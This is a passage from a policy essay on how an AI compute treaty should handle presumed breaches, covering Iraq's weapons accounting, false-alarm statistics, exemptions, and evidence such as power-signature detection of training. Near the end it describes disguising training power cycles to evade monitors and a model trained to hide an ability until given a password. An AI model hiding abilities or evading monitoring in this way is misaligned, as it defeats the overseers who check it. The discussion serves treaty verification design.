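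Israel attacked Iran the next day. It had been preparing the attack since long before the vote, so the finding did not cause it. But the sequence shows that a treaty body has little control over the use of force, even when its own procedure leaves time for further explanation. The public may also take a finding that inspectors cannot verify something as close to a finding of guilt.

### Iraq's missing records

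Iraq had to account for weapons that it said no longer existed. After the Gulf War of 1991, the Security Council ordered it to declare its chemical and biological weapons and give them up for destruction under international supervision. That summer Iraq secretly destroyed much of its stock and kept inadequate records. Until 1995 it also denied having had a biological weapons programme. Inspectors left in December 1998 and did not return until November 2002.

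Resolution 1441, which the Council adopted that month, gave Iraq 30 days to provide a "currently accurate, full, and complete declaration" of its weapons programmes. False statements or omissions, combined with a failure to cooperate fully, would be a further material breach. But the resolution did not state that the Council would presume Iraq had weapons if it could not account for them.

On 7 December Iraq submitted a declaration of about 12,000 pages, much of it repeated from earlier ones, and maintained that it had no banned weapons left. It had claimed to have used 6,500 more chemical bombs in the 1980s than an air force document recorded, and those bombs could have held about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent. Iraq also said it had destroyed its anthrax, which it put at about 8,500 litres, but it could not prove either the amount or the destruction.

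Hans Blix, who led the UN's chemical and biological inspections, told the Council in February 2003 about the missing chemical agent. "One must not jump to the conclusion that they exist," he said, but he added that they might. He wanted Iraq to hand over any weapons or provide credible evidence that they were gone. The American and British governments treated the gaps as a strong sign that Iraq was hiding weapons. They also relied on intelligence that turned out to be wrong, and invaded in March.

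The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team, searched the country after the invasion. Its main report, in 2004, found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991, with no credible sign that it had resumed production. Over the following years, American troops came across about 5,000 old chemical shells, warheads and bombs, many of them corroded. These dated from before 1991 and were not the active arsenal that the two governments had described. Iraq had been truthful in denying that it had such an arsenal, but had been unable to prove it.

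The difficulty arose partly because proper records had never existed. Fear may also have kept people quiet. Iraqi scientists later told investigators that they had dumped anthrax near one of Saddam Hussein's palaces in 1991 and had been afraid to admit it. Physical evidence could fill only some of the gaps. Before the war, Iraq dug up the remains of most of the 157 biological bombs it said it had destroyed, but inspectors could not work out from contaminated soil exactly how many litres of anthrax had gone into it.

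South Africa had an easier time when it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, after dismantling six nuclear bombs. Inspectors found a discrepancy in its figures for enriched uranium. The government wanted to be believed and had kept enough old operating records to support its account. It gave the inspectors those records and access to the sites they asked to see, and the agency eventually accepted the account.

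The Iraqi case shows why a failed explanation doesn't prove that the forbidden weapons exist. How much a failure should increase suspicion depends partly on how often an innocent state would fail too:

odds of guilt after a failure = odds before × (chance that a guilty state fails ÷ chance that an innocent state fails)

Suppose a state initially seems equally likely to be guilty or innocent, and a guilty state always fails to clear itself. If an innocent state with poor records would fail eight times in ten, a failure raises the probability of guilt from 50 to only 56 per cent. If an innocent state would fail once in ten, a failure raises the probability to 91 per cent. By 2002 Iraq was very likely to fail even if it was innocent, because it had already destroyed the weapons and much of the evidence.

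The Council still had reason to demand an explanation. Iraq had lied about its biological programme for four years, and it had created the gap by secretly destroying weapons that it was supposed to destroy under supervision. The demand also uncovered a violation. Iraq declared tests in which its Al Samoud 2 missile had flown further than the permitted 150 km, and inspectors supervised the destruction of about 70 of the missiles before the war.

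The Iraqi case shows that a state can break its duty to account for weapons without having any. A treaty should treat failure to account for weapons and possession of them as separate findings, because a failure to keep records may justify more inspections without justifying a war. However, one wrong conclusion about Iraq does not show how often such suspicions are wrong, and similar ones about North Korea proved correct.

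### How much chip data would reveal

The same two questions, how strongly the trigger points to the offence and how easily an innocent party can answer, can be asked about a gap in chip records:

| Trigger | How strongly it points to the offence | How easily an innocent party can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Shackles on a merchant ship | Very strongly | With difficulty, but few honest traders carried them |
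| Extra casks or food | Weakly without other signs | Easily, with a certificate or manifest |
| Missing plutonium at a large plant | Weakly if the gap is within normal error | Partly, with seals, cameras and a search of pipes and waste |
| Iraq's missing records | Moderately, given its earlier lies | Hardly at all, because proper records never existed |
| Missing records for a large group of chips | Weakly without other signs | Easily if reliable logs survive, hardly at all if they don't |

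AI chips are much more like casks than shackles, since the same hardware can do both permitted and prohibited work. A list of suspicious fittings modelled on Article VI would therefore catch almost every large AI developer. A more useful list would cover things that honest operators have no reason to install, such as a hidden cable that carries data around a monitoring device, or software that alters the logs.

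The customs certificate is a better precedent for ordinary equipment. The palm-oil trader explained the casks before sailing and put up security for their use, so a naval officer could check the explanation on the spot. An operator planning a large weather simulation could register the job beforehand and put up a bond. This would protect less well against cheating than the certificate did, because an officer could look inside a cask, but chips registered for a weather simulation could switch to a prohibited model within minutes.

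The 5,000 chips with no records in the earlier example are more like the plutonium gap, because at a large site an ordinary error can be big enough to hide the forbidden act. The IAEA's experience suggests treating such a gap as a reason to look for other evidence. In North Korea, that evidence came from chemical analysis, which revealed more than the government had expected. A treaty body would need evidence that is similarly independent of the operator, such as power readings from the electricity grid or testimony from engineers.

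Iraq's problem is the easiest for drafters to prevent. AI developers delete old logs to save storage, so many could not account for computing done years before a treaty took effect. Drafters could require states to keep specified records from a fixed date and apply the presumption only to computing after that date. An innocent state would then have a fair chance of clearing itself, and failure to do so would be stronger evidence against it.

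## The risk to benign large-scale computing

Permitted computing that meets the trigger is wrongly presumed to be a breach. How often this happens depends heavily on the trigger. One based on declared training compute can catch only operators who train models, whereas one based on unexplained chip time can catch anyone with a large enough computer. Good records protect an innocent operator only if the operator can show them to inspectors, and many owners of large computers would find that hard because they handle private messages or military secrets.

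### Who would be caught

Companies that run finished models for customers are probably the largest group of benign large-scale compute users. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) cites a reported estimate that inference uses about four times as much compute as training, and predicts a further shift towards inference. A limit on training compute does not apply to inference. But a company that deletes its users' questions to protect their privacy cannot re-run them for an inspector, so it may never be able to explain a gap in its records.

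Inference can also be part of training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers to a problem, a program scores them, and the developer adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The chips spend much of their time producing answers and exchange updates less often than in ordinary training. From outside, a prohibited run of this kind can look like a heavily used chatbot service, so legitimate chatbot services can look suspicious too.

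Scientific computing centres do enormous amounts of arithmetic without training anything. China's LineShine came first in the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers, in both June and November 2026. Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) gives its speed on the standard benchmark as 2.198 exaflops, or 2.198 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. At that speed, it would take less than a week to perform as many operations as the MIRI draft allows for training a model:

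10²⁴ operations ÷ 2.198 × 10¹⁸ operations per second ≈ 455,000 seconds ≈ 5.3 days

El Capitan, the American machine in second place, would need 6.4 days at the speed listed by TOP500 (2026). A computer owned by the Italian energy company Eni would need about 20 days.

Real simulations run much more slowly than this benchmark, because the processors spend most of their time waiting for data. On another test, designed to resemble such work, LineShine performs only 2.2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so 10²⁴ operations would take about 17 months. But a treaty body that measures unexplained chip time would count a week of ocean modelling as a week of possible training at full speed.

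LineShine has no specialised AI chips, but the MIRI draft (Scher et al.) would still cover it. The draft gives "every supercomputer" as an example of a cluster that states must register, and its definition of AI chips includes other hardware that could be effectively repurposed. LineShine reaches 7.92 × 10¹⁸ operations a second on a benchmark that allows less precise arithmetic, which is about the peak speed of 8,000 H100s. The draft's limit for an unregistered cluster is 16 H100s. LineShine's owner would have to admit inspectors and account for the machine's time even if it never trained a model.

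Classified computing is the hardest case. According to The Express Tribune (2026), the US government uses El Capitan to develop and maintain its nuclear weapons. The government would not let Chinese inspectors re-run those simulations, even if they complied with an AI treaty. If only detailed logs could rebut a presumption, a weapons laboratory would therefore find it almost impossible to rebut.

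A trigger based on training compute would leave these simulations alone but catch some scientific models. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, estimate the training compute of their own DNA model and several others:

| Model | What it learned from | Training compute (FLOP) | Time on 1,000 H100s at 40 per cent of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
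| Evo 2, largest version | DNA from all domains of life | 2.25 × 10²⁴ | 66 days |
| ESM3, largest version | Proteins | 1.07 × 10²⁴ | 31 days |
| xTrimo, largest version | Proteins | 6.0 × 10²³ | 18 days |
| Evo 1 | DNA, mostly from bacteria | 1.26 × 10²² | 9 hours |

Evo 2 and ESM3 exceed 10²⁴ FLOP, so the MIRI draft would prohibit training them unless an exception applied. The other two would need permission. Most biological models are smaller. Epoch AI finds that leading protein language models, such as the ESM series, use about ten times as much training compute as specialised ones like AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's shape. Weather models that learn from past data can also need relatively little compute. Google DeepMind trained GraphCast in about four weeks on 32 of Google's AI chips, which comes to roughly 10²² FLOP.

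The model clause for declared runs allows specialised models of any size, so the developers of Evo 2 could rebut the presumption by showing that it handles only DNA. A rival could reply by quoting Brixi and colleagues, who emphasise the model's "generalist capabilities". They mean that it can do many different tasks in biology, not that it can write an essay or plan a cyberattack. But Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* also puts Evo 2 and ESM3 in a "general-purpose" category with the leading language models. An annex that didn't define "specialised" carefully would allow this argument.

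Recommendation systems, which choose videos or adverts for each user, cause a different problem because companies keep retraining them as tastes and products change. If an online shop updates one model continuously on 1,000 H100s, it will have used 10²⁴ FLOP after 29 days. The model clause counts earlier training, so it would apply to the shop even if each update were small.

Driving models learn from video and simulated traffic, and most would be easy to recognise as specialised. Some newer ones, like many medical chatbots, start from a general model that processes both images and text. A presumption that such a chatbot is general-purpose might well be correct, even if a hospital uses it only to summarise patients' notes. Better evidence would not help the hospital in that case, because the fault would lie in the treaty's definition of a prohibited model.

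### How often an accusation would be right

The rarer breaches are, the larger the share of accusations that are wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that states run 10,000 large workloads in a year, of which 10 are prohibited. A trigger that flags 9 of those 10, and only 1 per cent of the other 9,990, would flag about 109 workloads. About 100 of them, or 92 per cent, would be permitted.

Now suppose that nine out of ten innocent states can rebut the presumption and that no guilty state can. About 10 wrong findings remain beside 9 right ones, so the tribunal would be wrong slightly more often than right. The result changes a great deal with the assumptions:

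| Assumption | Breaches found | Wrong findings | Share of findings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 9 | 10 | 47 per cent |
| Only 1 of the 10,000 workloads is prohibited | 0.9 on average | 10 | 8 per cent |
| The trigger catches 0.1 per cent of permitted workloads | 9 | 1 | 90 per cent |
| Only half of innocent states can rebut | 9 | 50 | 15 per cent |

A more precise trigger helps most here, because it spares innocent states from defending themselves. Making rebuttal easier also reduces wrong findings, but all 100 states would still have to open their records.

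A state with many secrets would also face more false findings than an open one, even if both followed the treaty equally well. A university that publishes its data might nearly always be able to rebut the presumption, while a weapons laboratory might hardly ever be able to.

When a breach is only 8 per cent likely, probability cannot justify presuming one. The presumption would have to be justified by the accused state's better access to evidence, or by the harm a missed breach could do.

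### Weighing the two errors

It can make sense to act on a suspicion that is probably wrong if acting costs little and doing nothing could cost a lot. Let p be the probability of a breach, F the cost of a false finding and M the cost of a missed one. Presuming a breach has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and not presuming one has an expected cost of p × M. The treaty body should therefore presume a breach when

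p ÷ (1 − p) > F ÷ M

The left side is the odds of a breach. For workloads that meet the trigger in the example, the odds are 9 to 100, or 0.09.

Suppose the presumption leads only to an inspection. An unnecessary inspection costs 1 unit, and inspecting a real breach in time prevents 100 units of harm. F ÷ M is 0.01, well below 0.09, so the treaty body should inspect all 109 workloads. It would spend 109 units and prevent 900 units of harm.

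Sanctions are harder to justify. Suppose they do 50 units of harm to an innocent state and prevent 100 units if the state is guilty, which makes F ÷ M 0.5. Imposing them as soon as states met the trigger would do 5,000 units of harm to innocent states and prevent 900. After the rebuttals, the odds of a breach are 9 to 10, or 0.9, so sanctions would pass the test, but they would still do 500 units of harm to innocent states.

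M should include only the harm that sanctions can still prevent, though. If a guilty state has already trained the model and secretly stored copies of it, sanctions might prevent only 40 units of harm. F ÷ M would then be 1.25, and sanctions would fail the test even if the state's rebuttal failed.

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, recommends using a compute threshold as a filter that triggers further scrutiny, which fits these results. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, go further and propose that unusual compute readings should automatically trigger inspections. They note that governments have tended not to request a challenge inspection when the suspected violator has a powerful ally. With an automatic trigger, no government would have to make an accusation. At these costs, an 8 per cent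 chance of finding a breach is enough to justify the visit.

But some inspections do more harm than others. A visit to a nuclear weapons laboratory might expose secrets worth 20 units. F ÷ M would then be 0.2, so the trigger alone would not justify the visit. The treaty body would need other evidence or a less intrusive check, such as a power reading.

### A weakening proxy

The trigger would also become less accurate over time, because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same training compute. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Suppose training a model with some dangerous ability takes 10²⁴ FLOP today. The requirement would fall to 10²² FLOP, below which the MIRI draft requires no permission, in a little over four years at the slowest of these rates and in less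 than 14 months at the fastest.

The wide range shows how little anyone knows about the pace, and progress can come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most language models, alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. Their draft would restrict research into better algorithms, partly to stop such advances from undermining the limit. A treaty that limited only compute would not protect against them.

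Distillation also weakens the proxy, because a small model trained on a large model's answers acquires some of the large model's abilities for much less compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also mentions fine-tuning, which typically takes less than 1 per cent of the compute used in the original training. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, addresses distillation. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn explain in *Beyond FLOPs* that the law covers both very large models and the models that developers distil from them.

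A developer can also use more compute after training, for instance by letting a model reason for longer or try a problem many times and keep the best answer. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), repeated inference may let a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP match one trained with 10²⁶. None of the legal thresholds the paper compares places any duty on inference.

*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* suggests a rough correction that combines both kinds of compute:

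capability score = a × log(training compute) + b × log(inference compute)

The weights a and b would be hard to agree on. An operator can also increase inference compute at any time after declaring a model, so a treaty body could not settle the score before training began.

Supporters of compute thresholds acknowledge much of this. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) find that the link between a model's initial training compute and its abilities has weakened. They still consider compute the best measure available before a model is in use. But because it tracks a fixed level of ability poorly over time, they recommend using it to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

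That recommendation is poorly suited to a treaty meant to prevent a particular danger. A threshold that picks out the top 20 models has to rise as leading developers use more compute. But a limit meant to keep a dangerous ability out of reach has to fall if better algorithms reduce the compute needed for it, so the drafters cannot use one number for both purposes.

Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn conclude that any FLOP threshold will catch some low-risk models and miss some high-risk ones. Moving it reduces one kind of error and increases the other. Brixi and colleagues compare ten biology and language models. Five exceed 10²⁴ FLOP, eight exceed 10²³ and all ten exceed 10²². The smallest of the language models is Pythia, which a non-profit group released in 2023 so that researchers could study how such models learn. In the invented example, a lower threshold would catch more prohibited workloads,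 but the number of harmless ones caught would probably grow faster, since small training runs are much more common than large ones.

### Deterred science and catastrophic stakes

Some people give up useful projects because they fear a wrong finding, and a count of wrong findings leaves them out. Louis Kaplow, an economist and law professor at Harvard, analysed this effect in *Burden of Proof* (2012). If courts require less evidence to hold people liable, they deter more harmful conduct, but they also deter harmless conduct that could be mistaken for it. Kaplow argues that the amount of proof required should depend on how much of each kind of conduct it deters and on the alternatives, such as larger penalties or more thorough enforcement.

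Suppose a permitted training run is worth $1 million to a country. In the example, the chance that the run meets the trigger and the rebuttal then fails is 0.01 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. If a finding of breach would cost the country $500 million, the expected loss is $500,000, so the run should go ahead. If only half of innocent states could rebut the presumption, the expected loss would be $2.5 million, and a cautious government would stop the run, which no tribunal would count as an error.

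Kaplow's analysis also exposes a weakness in the error-cost rule, which takes the odds of a breach as given even though they depend partly on the rule of proof. A strict presumption might deter nearly all cheating, in which case almost everyone who still met the trigger would be innocent. Drafters applying the error-cost rule would then drop the presumption, and the cheating might resume. Drafters therefore need to ask how states would behave under each rule of proof, as well as how many cases a tribunal would get wrong.

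There are reasonable predictions, but little direct evidence, of how a treaty would deter useful computing. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn worry that developers might stop training just below a threshold and release models that make more mistakes. They also think thresholds might push developers towards designs that need less compute, whether or not those designs are better.

In biology, the loss might be fairly small for now. Epoch AI thinks progress depends more on the amount and quality of data than on compute. The training compute reported for biological models ranges from about 10¹⁷ to 10²⁴ FLOP, so very few would exceed the MIRI limit. However, universities produce most of the publicly documented models, and a university department is less likely than a large company to have lawyers who can prepare a rebuttal. Weather centres, by contrast, can't easily reduce their computing without making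 their forecasts worse.

The opposing argument is that a missed breach could do so much harm that many false findings would be worth accepting. In the error-cost rule, M would be so large that F would hardly matter. Scher and colleagues consider even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction unacceptable. They point out that governments already impose strict safety rules on risks that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people.

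This argument holds even if the chance of catastrophe is quite low. If missing one prohibited run adds a one-in-a-million chance that all 8 billion people die, the expected loss is 8,000 lives, and most people would accept many mistaken inspections, or even shutdowns, to avoid it. Someone who thinks the chance is one in a trillion would reach a very different conclusion.

Even people who put M very high accept that F counts for something. If the stakes could justify any number of false findings, they could also justify any trigger, including one that caught every games console. Scher and colleagues instead set their limit on unregistered clusters high enough to spare hobbyists, and they say it is "certainly not morally desirable" to monitor consumer computers. They also admit that their agreement would give up some benefits of AI and impose costs on industry.

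False findings can also cause catastrophes. A nuclear-armed state sanctioned for a training run it never carried out might leave the treaty and start a secret programme, and the invasion of Iraq shows that a state's failure to explain itself can contribute to a war. If a false finding adds a small chance of nuclear war, F also includes a small chance of an enormous loss. The stakes are a strong reason to investigate quickly and perhaps to stop suspicious work for a few days, but a much weaker reason to declare a state guilty when an inspection would prevent the same harm.

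### Reducing false alarms

Exempting harmless sectors is the most obvious remedy. Article IV of the MIRI draft lets the technical body make exceptions for activities such as self-driving vehicles, medical technology and safety tests. These activities can exceed the 10²⁴ FLOP limit if they are supervised. However, the United States and China could each veto an exception to hold back a competitor, as they could with permission for medium-sized runs.

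A state could also abuse an exemption by labeling a prohibited project as harmless, for example as work for a hospital, so inspectors would have to check the work itself as well as who ordered it.

Not all scientific models are harmless, either. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump later revoked, set a stricter threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences (10²³ FLOP) than for most other models (10²⁶ FLOP). Epoch AI found documented safeguards for only 1.4 per cent of biological models other than leading language models. Brixi and colleagues excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms from Evo 2's training data. Their tests suggest that this worked, but they warn that further training might undo it. A medical or biological exemption should therefore depend on the model's data and abilities, and should end if somebody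 retrains the model for another purpose.

Classified computing would be the most dangerous sector to exempt. Governments would demand an exemption, and a state could then hide a prohibited training run in any building it called a weapons laboratory. A safer exemption might cover only a fixed number of chips on a machine poorly suited to training, and leave power and network monitors in place outside the secret area.

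Advance clearance avoids some of these problems because the operator has to describe a particular piece of work. It suits supercomputing centres, which usually allocate machine time months ahead. Chatbot companies cannot know what their users will ask, so it suits them less well, but they could get clearance to run a particular model on particular chips.

Suppose clearance removed 80 of the 100 harmless workloads that met the trigger in the example. If nine in ten of the remaining states could still rebut the presumption, wrong findings would fall from 10 to 2. But if 3 of the 9 guilty states also obtained clearance under a false description, the treaty would miss 4 breaches instead of 1. To limit this, inspectors would need to make surprise checks on cleared work, and clearance should lapse when the operator changes the code or hardware. Like the permissions in the MIRI draft, clearance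 would need a deadline for decisions so that officials could not hold up a rival's application. Officials could also pass an applicant's plans to a company at home, so the treaty could bar them from working for competitors for some years afterwards.

The MIRI draft also limits training runs above 10²² FLOP to a list of approved methods, which the technical body maintains. An honest developer can check its code against the list before training, and inspectors can look specifically for unlisted methods. But a model trained with a listed method can still be harmful, because a transformer can learn either protein sequences or computer hacking.

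A list can also exclude useful work. Evo 2 uses a new design that Brixi and colleagues found up to three times faster than a standard transformer on very long stretches of DNA. Under the draft, its developers would have had to get the design approved first. The delay is partly intentional, because faster training methods weaken a compute limit. But whoever controls the list could approve methods that suit their own companies and leave competitors waiting. Published reasons and a right of appeal would make this favoritism harder, although publishing the details of a new method might spread the knowledge that the list was meant to restrict.

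Regulators need to revise the limit regularly if compute is becoming a weaker proxy. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends letting regulators change thresholds quickly, as the European Commission can under the AI Act without a full vote of Parliament. California must review its definition of a frontier model by January 2027. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body can change a limit immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lasts 30 days unless the Executive Council agrees to keep it.

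A fast procedure like this is open to abuse. If the limit fell from 10²⁴ to 5 × 10²³ FLOP, a model the size of xTrimo would become illegal. A government with influence over the technical body could time such a cut to stop a rival's project. The treaty could protect runs that states had already declared, but developers might then rush to declare large runs before each review. A reasonable compromise would let inspectors pause a declared run only if they found a specific danger. Either the United States or China could also abuse the procedure by refusing to agree to a new limit, which would keep an outdated one in place.

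Compensation reduces the harm from false alarms without making them rarer. US law offers some precedent. Scher and colleagues note that the Constitution lets the government take private property for public use if it pays the owner, and they suggest this as a legal route for moving chips into monitored sites. A treaty fund could similarly pay operators when inspectors stopped permitted work. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour for each H100, a week's halt at a facility with 100,000 of them would cost about $34 million. Compensation would make useful projects less risky to start and give the treaty body a reason to avoid careless orders.

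An operator could exploit the compensation fund by deliberately leaving a suspicious gap in its monitoring data, waiting for inspectors to shut down its idle chips, and then producing complete records and claiming payment. To discourage this, the fund could pay only operators that reported the gap promptly and kept the required logs, and could base payment on the work they had scheduled. All the treaty parties should contribute to the fund, because inspectors who had to pay compensation from their own budget might hesitate to stop a dangerous run. Payment months later would be little help to a weather service tracking a hurricane, so inspectors should be able to let urgent work continue under supervision.

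## What a state would have to show, and what follows if it cannot

Advance clearance and compensation make false alarms less harmful, but an accused state still has to answer the accusation. Suppose that 5,000 H100s in a registered data centre have no records for six days, long enough to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, and that the treaty presumes they trained a prohibited model. The state then finds backup logs that everyone accepts as genuine. What the logs must show depends on the state's defence, which might be that the computation was smaller than alleged, that it wasn't training, that it trained a permitted kind of model, or that the gap came from a fault.

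### A smaller computation

The accuser's estimate assumes that the chips ran at 40 per cent of peak. If the logs show that they spent most of their time waiting for data and averaged 15 per cent, the total falls well below the limit:

5,000 chips × 989 × 10¹² operations per second × 0.15 × 518,400 seconds ≈ 3.8 × 10²³ FLOP

If the state claims that the chips were training a model, the verifier can test the claim by repeating some of the work. Developers regularly save copies, called checkpoints, of a model during training. The verifier starts from one checkpoint, repeats the logged steps and checks whether they produce the next checkpoint. The logged code also shows how many operations each step takes. If the run had 40,000 steps, repeating 400 chosen at random would take about 1 per cent of the original computation.

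Harack and colleagues use "proof of training" to mean evidence that a particular model came from a particular record of code, data and checkpoints. They note that repeating an entire run would take as much compute as the original, and that the newest hardware may not reproduce results exactly, so the parties would have to agree on how large a mismatch to ignore.

The power readings also have to fit the logged total, as with any declared work. The verifier would see the code, the sampled data and parts of the unfinished model, so the state would have to reveal a lot to settle a dispute about a number.

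The burden of proof also depends on the trigger. If the trigger is a run above the limit, the accuser must prove the run's size, and the state only has to leave the tribunal unconvinced. If the trigger is a gap in chip records, the treaty presumes a large run based on what the chips could have done, and the state must prove that it used less compute.

### Computing that was not training

Training and inference usually produce different power readings, partly because chips that train a model together must keep exchanging results. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) mentions that when Meta trained Llama 3.1, power use across the data centre jumped instantly by tens of megawatts. A developer could probably disguise such jumps cheaply, for example by adding servers to the job gradually.

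The regular rhythm of training may be harder to disguise. The chips draw more power while they calculate and less while they exchange results, in a cycle that lasts about a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method that tracks this cycle as it speeds up and slows down. In simulations, the method detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. It needs only two power readings a second.

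They also tested eight ways of hiding the cycle. The most effective, varying the amount of work in each step enormously, hid training in up to 73 per cent of the five-minute recordings. Over a whole day, the detection method still caught at least 87 per cent of such runs. In small training experiments, a developer who varied the work this much needed 93 to 267 per cent more compute to get an equally good model.

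If the meter at the accused data centre kept working, six days without such a cycle would be good evidence that the chips weren't training a model together. A cycle would be weaker evidence that they were. Kimpson and colleagues warn that their method also picks up other work with a similarly regular schedule. A weather simulation that alternates between calculating and exchanging data might set it off. Kimpson and colleagues have not yet tested the method on power readings from a real data centre.

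A sensor on each chip could give more detail. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe around the power supply of an Nvidia H200 chip. Software trained only on permitted work flagged anything that looked different. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among answers to users, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. The test used one chip and a small model, so it doesn't show how well the method would work across thousands of chips.

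The method could help an innocent state with poor records. When Kimpson left recordings of an idle chip out of the reference set, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 per cent of the time the chip was idle. An operator could cause similar false alarms by forgetting to record one kind of permitted work. If the treaty body had kept the current readings, inspectors could watch the operator repeat that work and compare the new readings with the old ones.

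But they would have to control the chip while they recorded it. Adding 18 five-second stretches of training to 340 stretches of permitted work stopped the monitor from detecting one kind of hidden training, and the monitor raised no alarms that would have revealed the mistake.

The two kinds of sensor also reveal different amounts of information. Harack and colleagues note that reading one chip a thousand times a second can leak the data it is processing, but that readings added together over many chips or longer periods do not carry the same risk. A slow meter for the whole building is therefore fairly safe. Kimpson's probe took nearly 200,000 readings a second, so a state would probably want sealed equipment to analyse them and report only whether the work matched.

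### Training of a permitted kind

Suppose instead that the state admits the chips trained a model with slightly more than 10²⁴ FLOP, but says the model only designs proteins. The state could give inspectors supervised access to the code and data, let them repeat part of the training to confirm that the model came from that data, and let them test the finished model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates physical inspection as ready to use now, but it cites researchers who consider the highest level of AI auditing, which includes destructive tests of hardware samples and continuous monitoring for deception, "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

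This is the hardest defence to prove because it depends on what the model can do. Inspectors can compare an amount of computation with a limit, and the pattern of a power supply with earlier recordings. Uppsala University (2026) contrasts AI with sarin, a nerve agent with no civilian use. Inspectors can check whether sarin is present, but with AI they may have to judge whether an ability is dangerous.

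Tests of the finished model can show that it has an ability but not that it lacks one. Harack and colleagues point out that users often keep discovering new abilities for months after a model's release. A developer that wanted to cheat could also train a model to hide an ability until somebody entered a password, and the usual tests might never reveal it.

The data can be ambiguous too. Suppose that 5 per cent of the protein model's training data was ordinary text, so that scientists could give it instructions in English. If the whole run took 10²⁴ FLOP, about 5 × 10²² FLOP went into learning from text, roughly a sixth of what OpenAI used to train GPT-3, its 2020 language model. A more accurate count of FLOP wouldn't help the tribunal decide whether the protein model is still specialised.

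The treaty could avoid some of this difficulty if it defined permitted models by their training data and methods. The state could then prove its case with genuine records and a partial rerun of the training. But data is only a proxy for what a model can do. Harack and colleagues warn that a model might learn something dangerous from data that looks harmless, and that inspectors would struggle to recognise data written by a more capable model.

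A definition based on data is still the better choice for the presumption, because an honest developer can satisfy it. The accuser could then try to show that the model has a prohibited ability. If the supposed protein model wrote working computer viruses during a test, that would be strong evidence, and the tribunal could reopen the case. Each side would have a realistic chance of proving what it has to prove.

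The defence also exposes the developer more than any other would, because inspectors would see the developer's data and training methods and would have to use the finished model. A competitor who obtained the model wouldn't need to repeat the training.

### A fault in the monitoring

A state that blames a fault should be able to produce the broken part, the repair record and readings from other equipment. If a cooling failure shut down the hall, the electricity company's meter would show a sharp fall in demand for those six days. That would explain the missing records and show that the chips couldn't have trained anything.

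A broken network monitor helps the state less, because it explains the missing traffic records but the chips might have worked normally throughout. The treaty could let proof of an accidental fault cancel the presumption, even if nobody can establish what the chips did. The accuser would then have to prove a breach with other evidence. The presumption should remain if the operator caused or hid the fault, since otherwise a state could easily escape it by breaking a sensor. The agreed fault budget could cover short, ordinary failures without a hearing.

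### How convincing the answer must be

The treaty could require the state to raise a real doubt about the breach, to show that it was more likely innocent than not, or to prove its innocence by clear and convincing evidence. Courts don't attach exact probabilities to these standards, but setting the required probability of innocence at 25, just over 50 and 75 per cent respectively illustrates how much the choice matters.

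Suppose that after the trigger, the tribunal thinks that guilt and innocence are equally likely. The odds calculation used for Iraq's missing records works here too: the state's evidence multiplies the odds of innocence by the number of times likelier an innocent state is to have it. For an innocent state, the result depends heavily on its records:

| What the state can produce | How many times likelier an innocent state is to have it | Probability of innocence | Strictest standard it meets |
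|---|---|---|---|
| Complete logs that pass a partial repeat | 20 | 95 per cent | Clear and convincing |
| Power readings and half of the logs | 2 | 67 per cent | More likely than not |
| Engineers' testimony, with the logs lost | 0.5 | 33 per cent | Real doubt |

The numbers are invented. The last ratio is below one because a guilty state has more reason to lose its logs than an innocent one. All three states are innocent, but only the one with complete records would meet the strictest standard.

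The most lenient standard would protect all three, but a guilty state could also meet it by deleting its logs and coaching a few engineers. If a state declared its run or kept the required records, requiring it to show that it is more likely than not innocent seems a sensible compromise. If a state lost its records in an accident that it reported at the time, the tribunal should accept other evidence and not count the loss against it.

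The model clause requires clear and convincing evidence from a state that hid a run, and drafters might demand the same of one that deliberately destroyed its logs. But if the state also has to prove that its model lacks certain abilities, this standard could make the presumption almost conclusive, as the presumption in American law on goods from Xinjiang is in practice. This would punish concealment by making a defence nearly impossible. A separate penalty for concealment would be clearer.

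### Reassurance and secrecy

In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a ban on nuclear tests, but the United States wanted seven. Instruments couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but inspectors sent to check might also spy. Both numbers reflected political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that neither came from a technical expert. The two sides failed to agree on a complete ban, and the treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests.

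Daley, the chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, thinks AI agreements could get caught in a similar loop. To check the size of a training run, inspectors may need to see how a data centre connects its chips and how hard it uses them. The same access could also show them which sites do military work and how quickly the country could mobilise its computing power. The inspected state therefore restricts access, which leaves its rival unsure whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the rival state use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which make the inspected state more afraid of spying.

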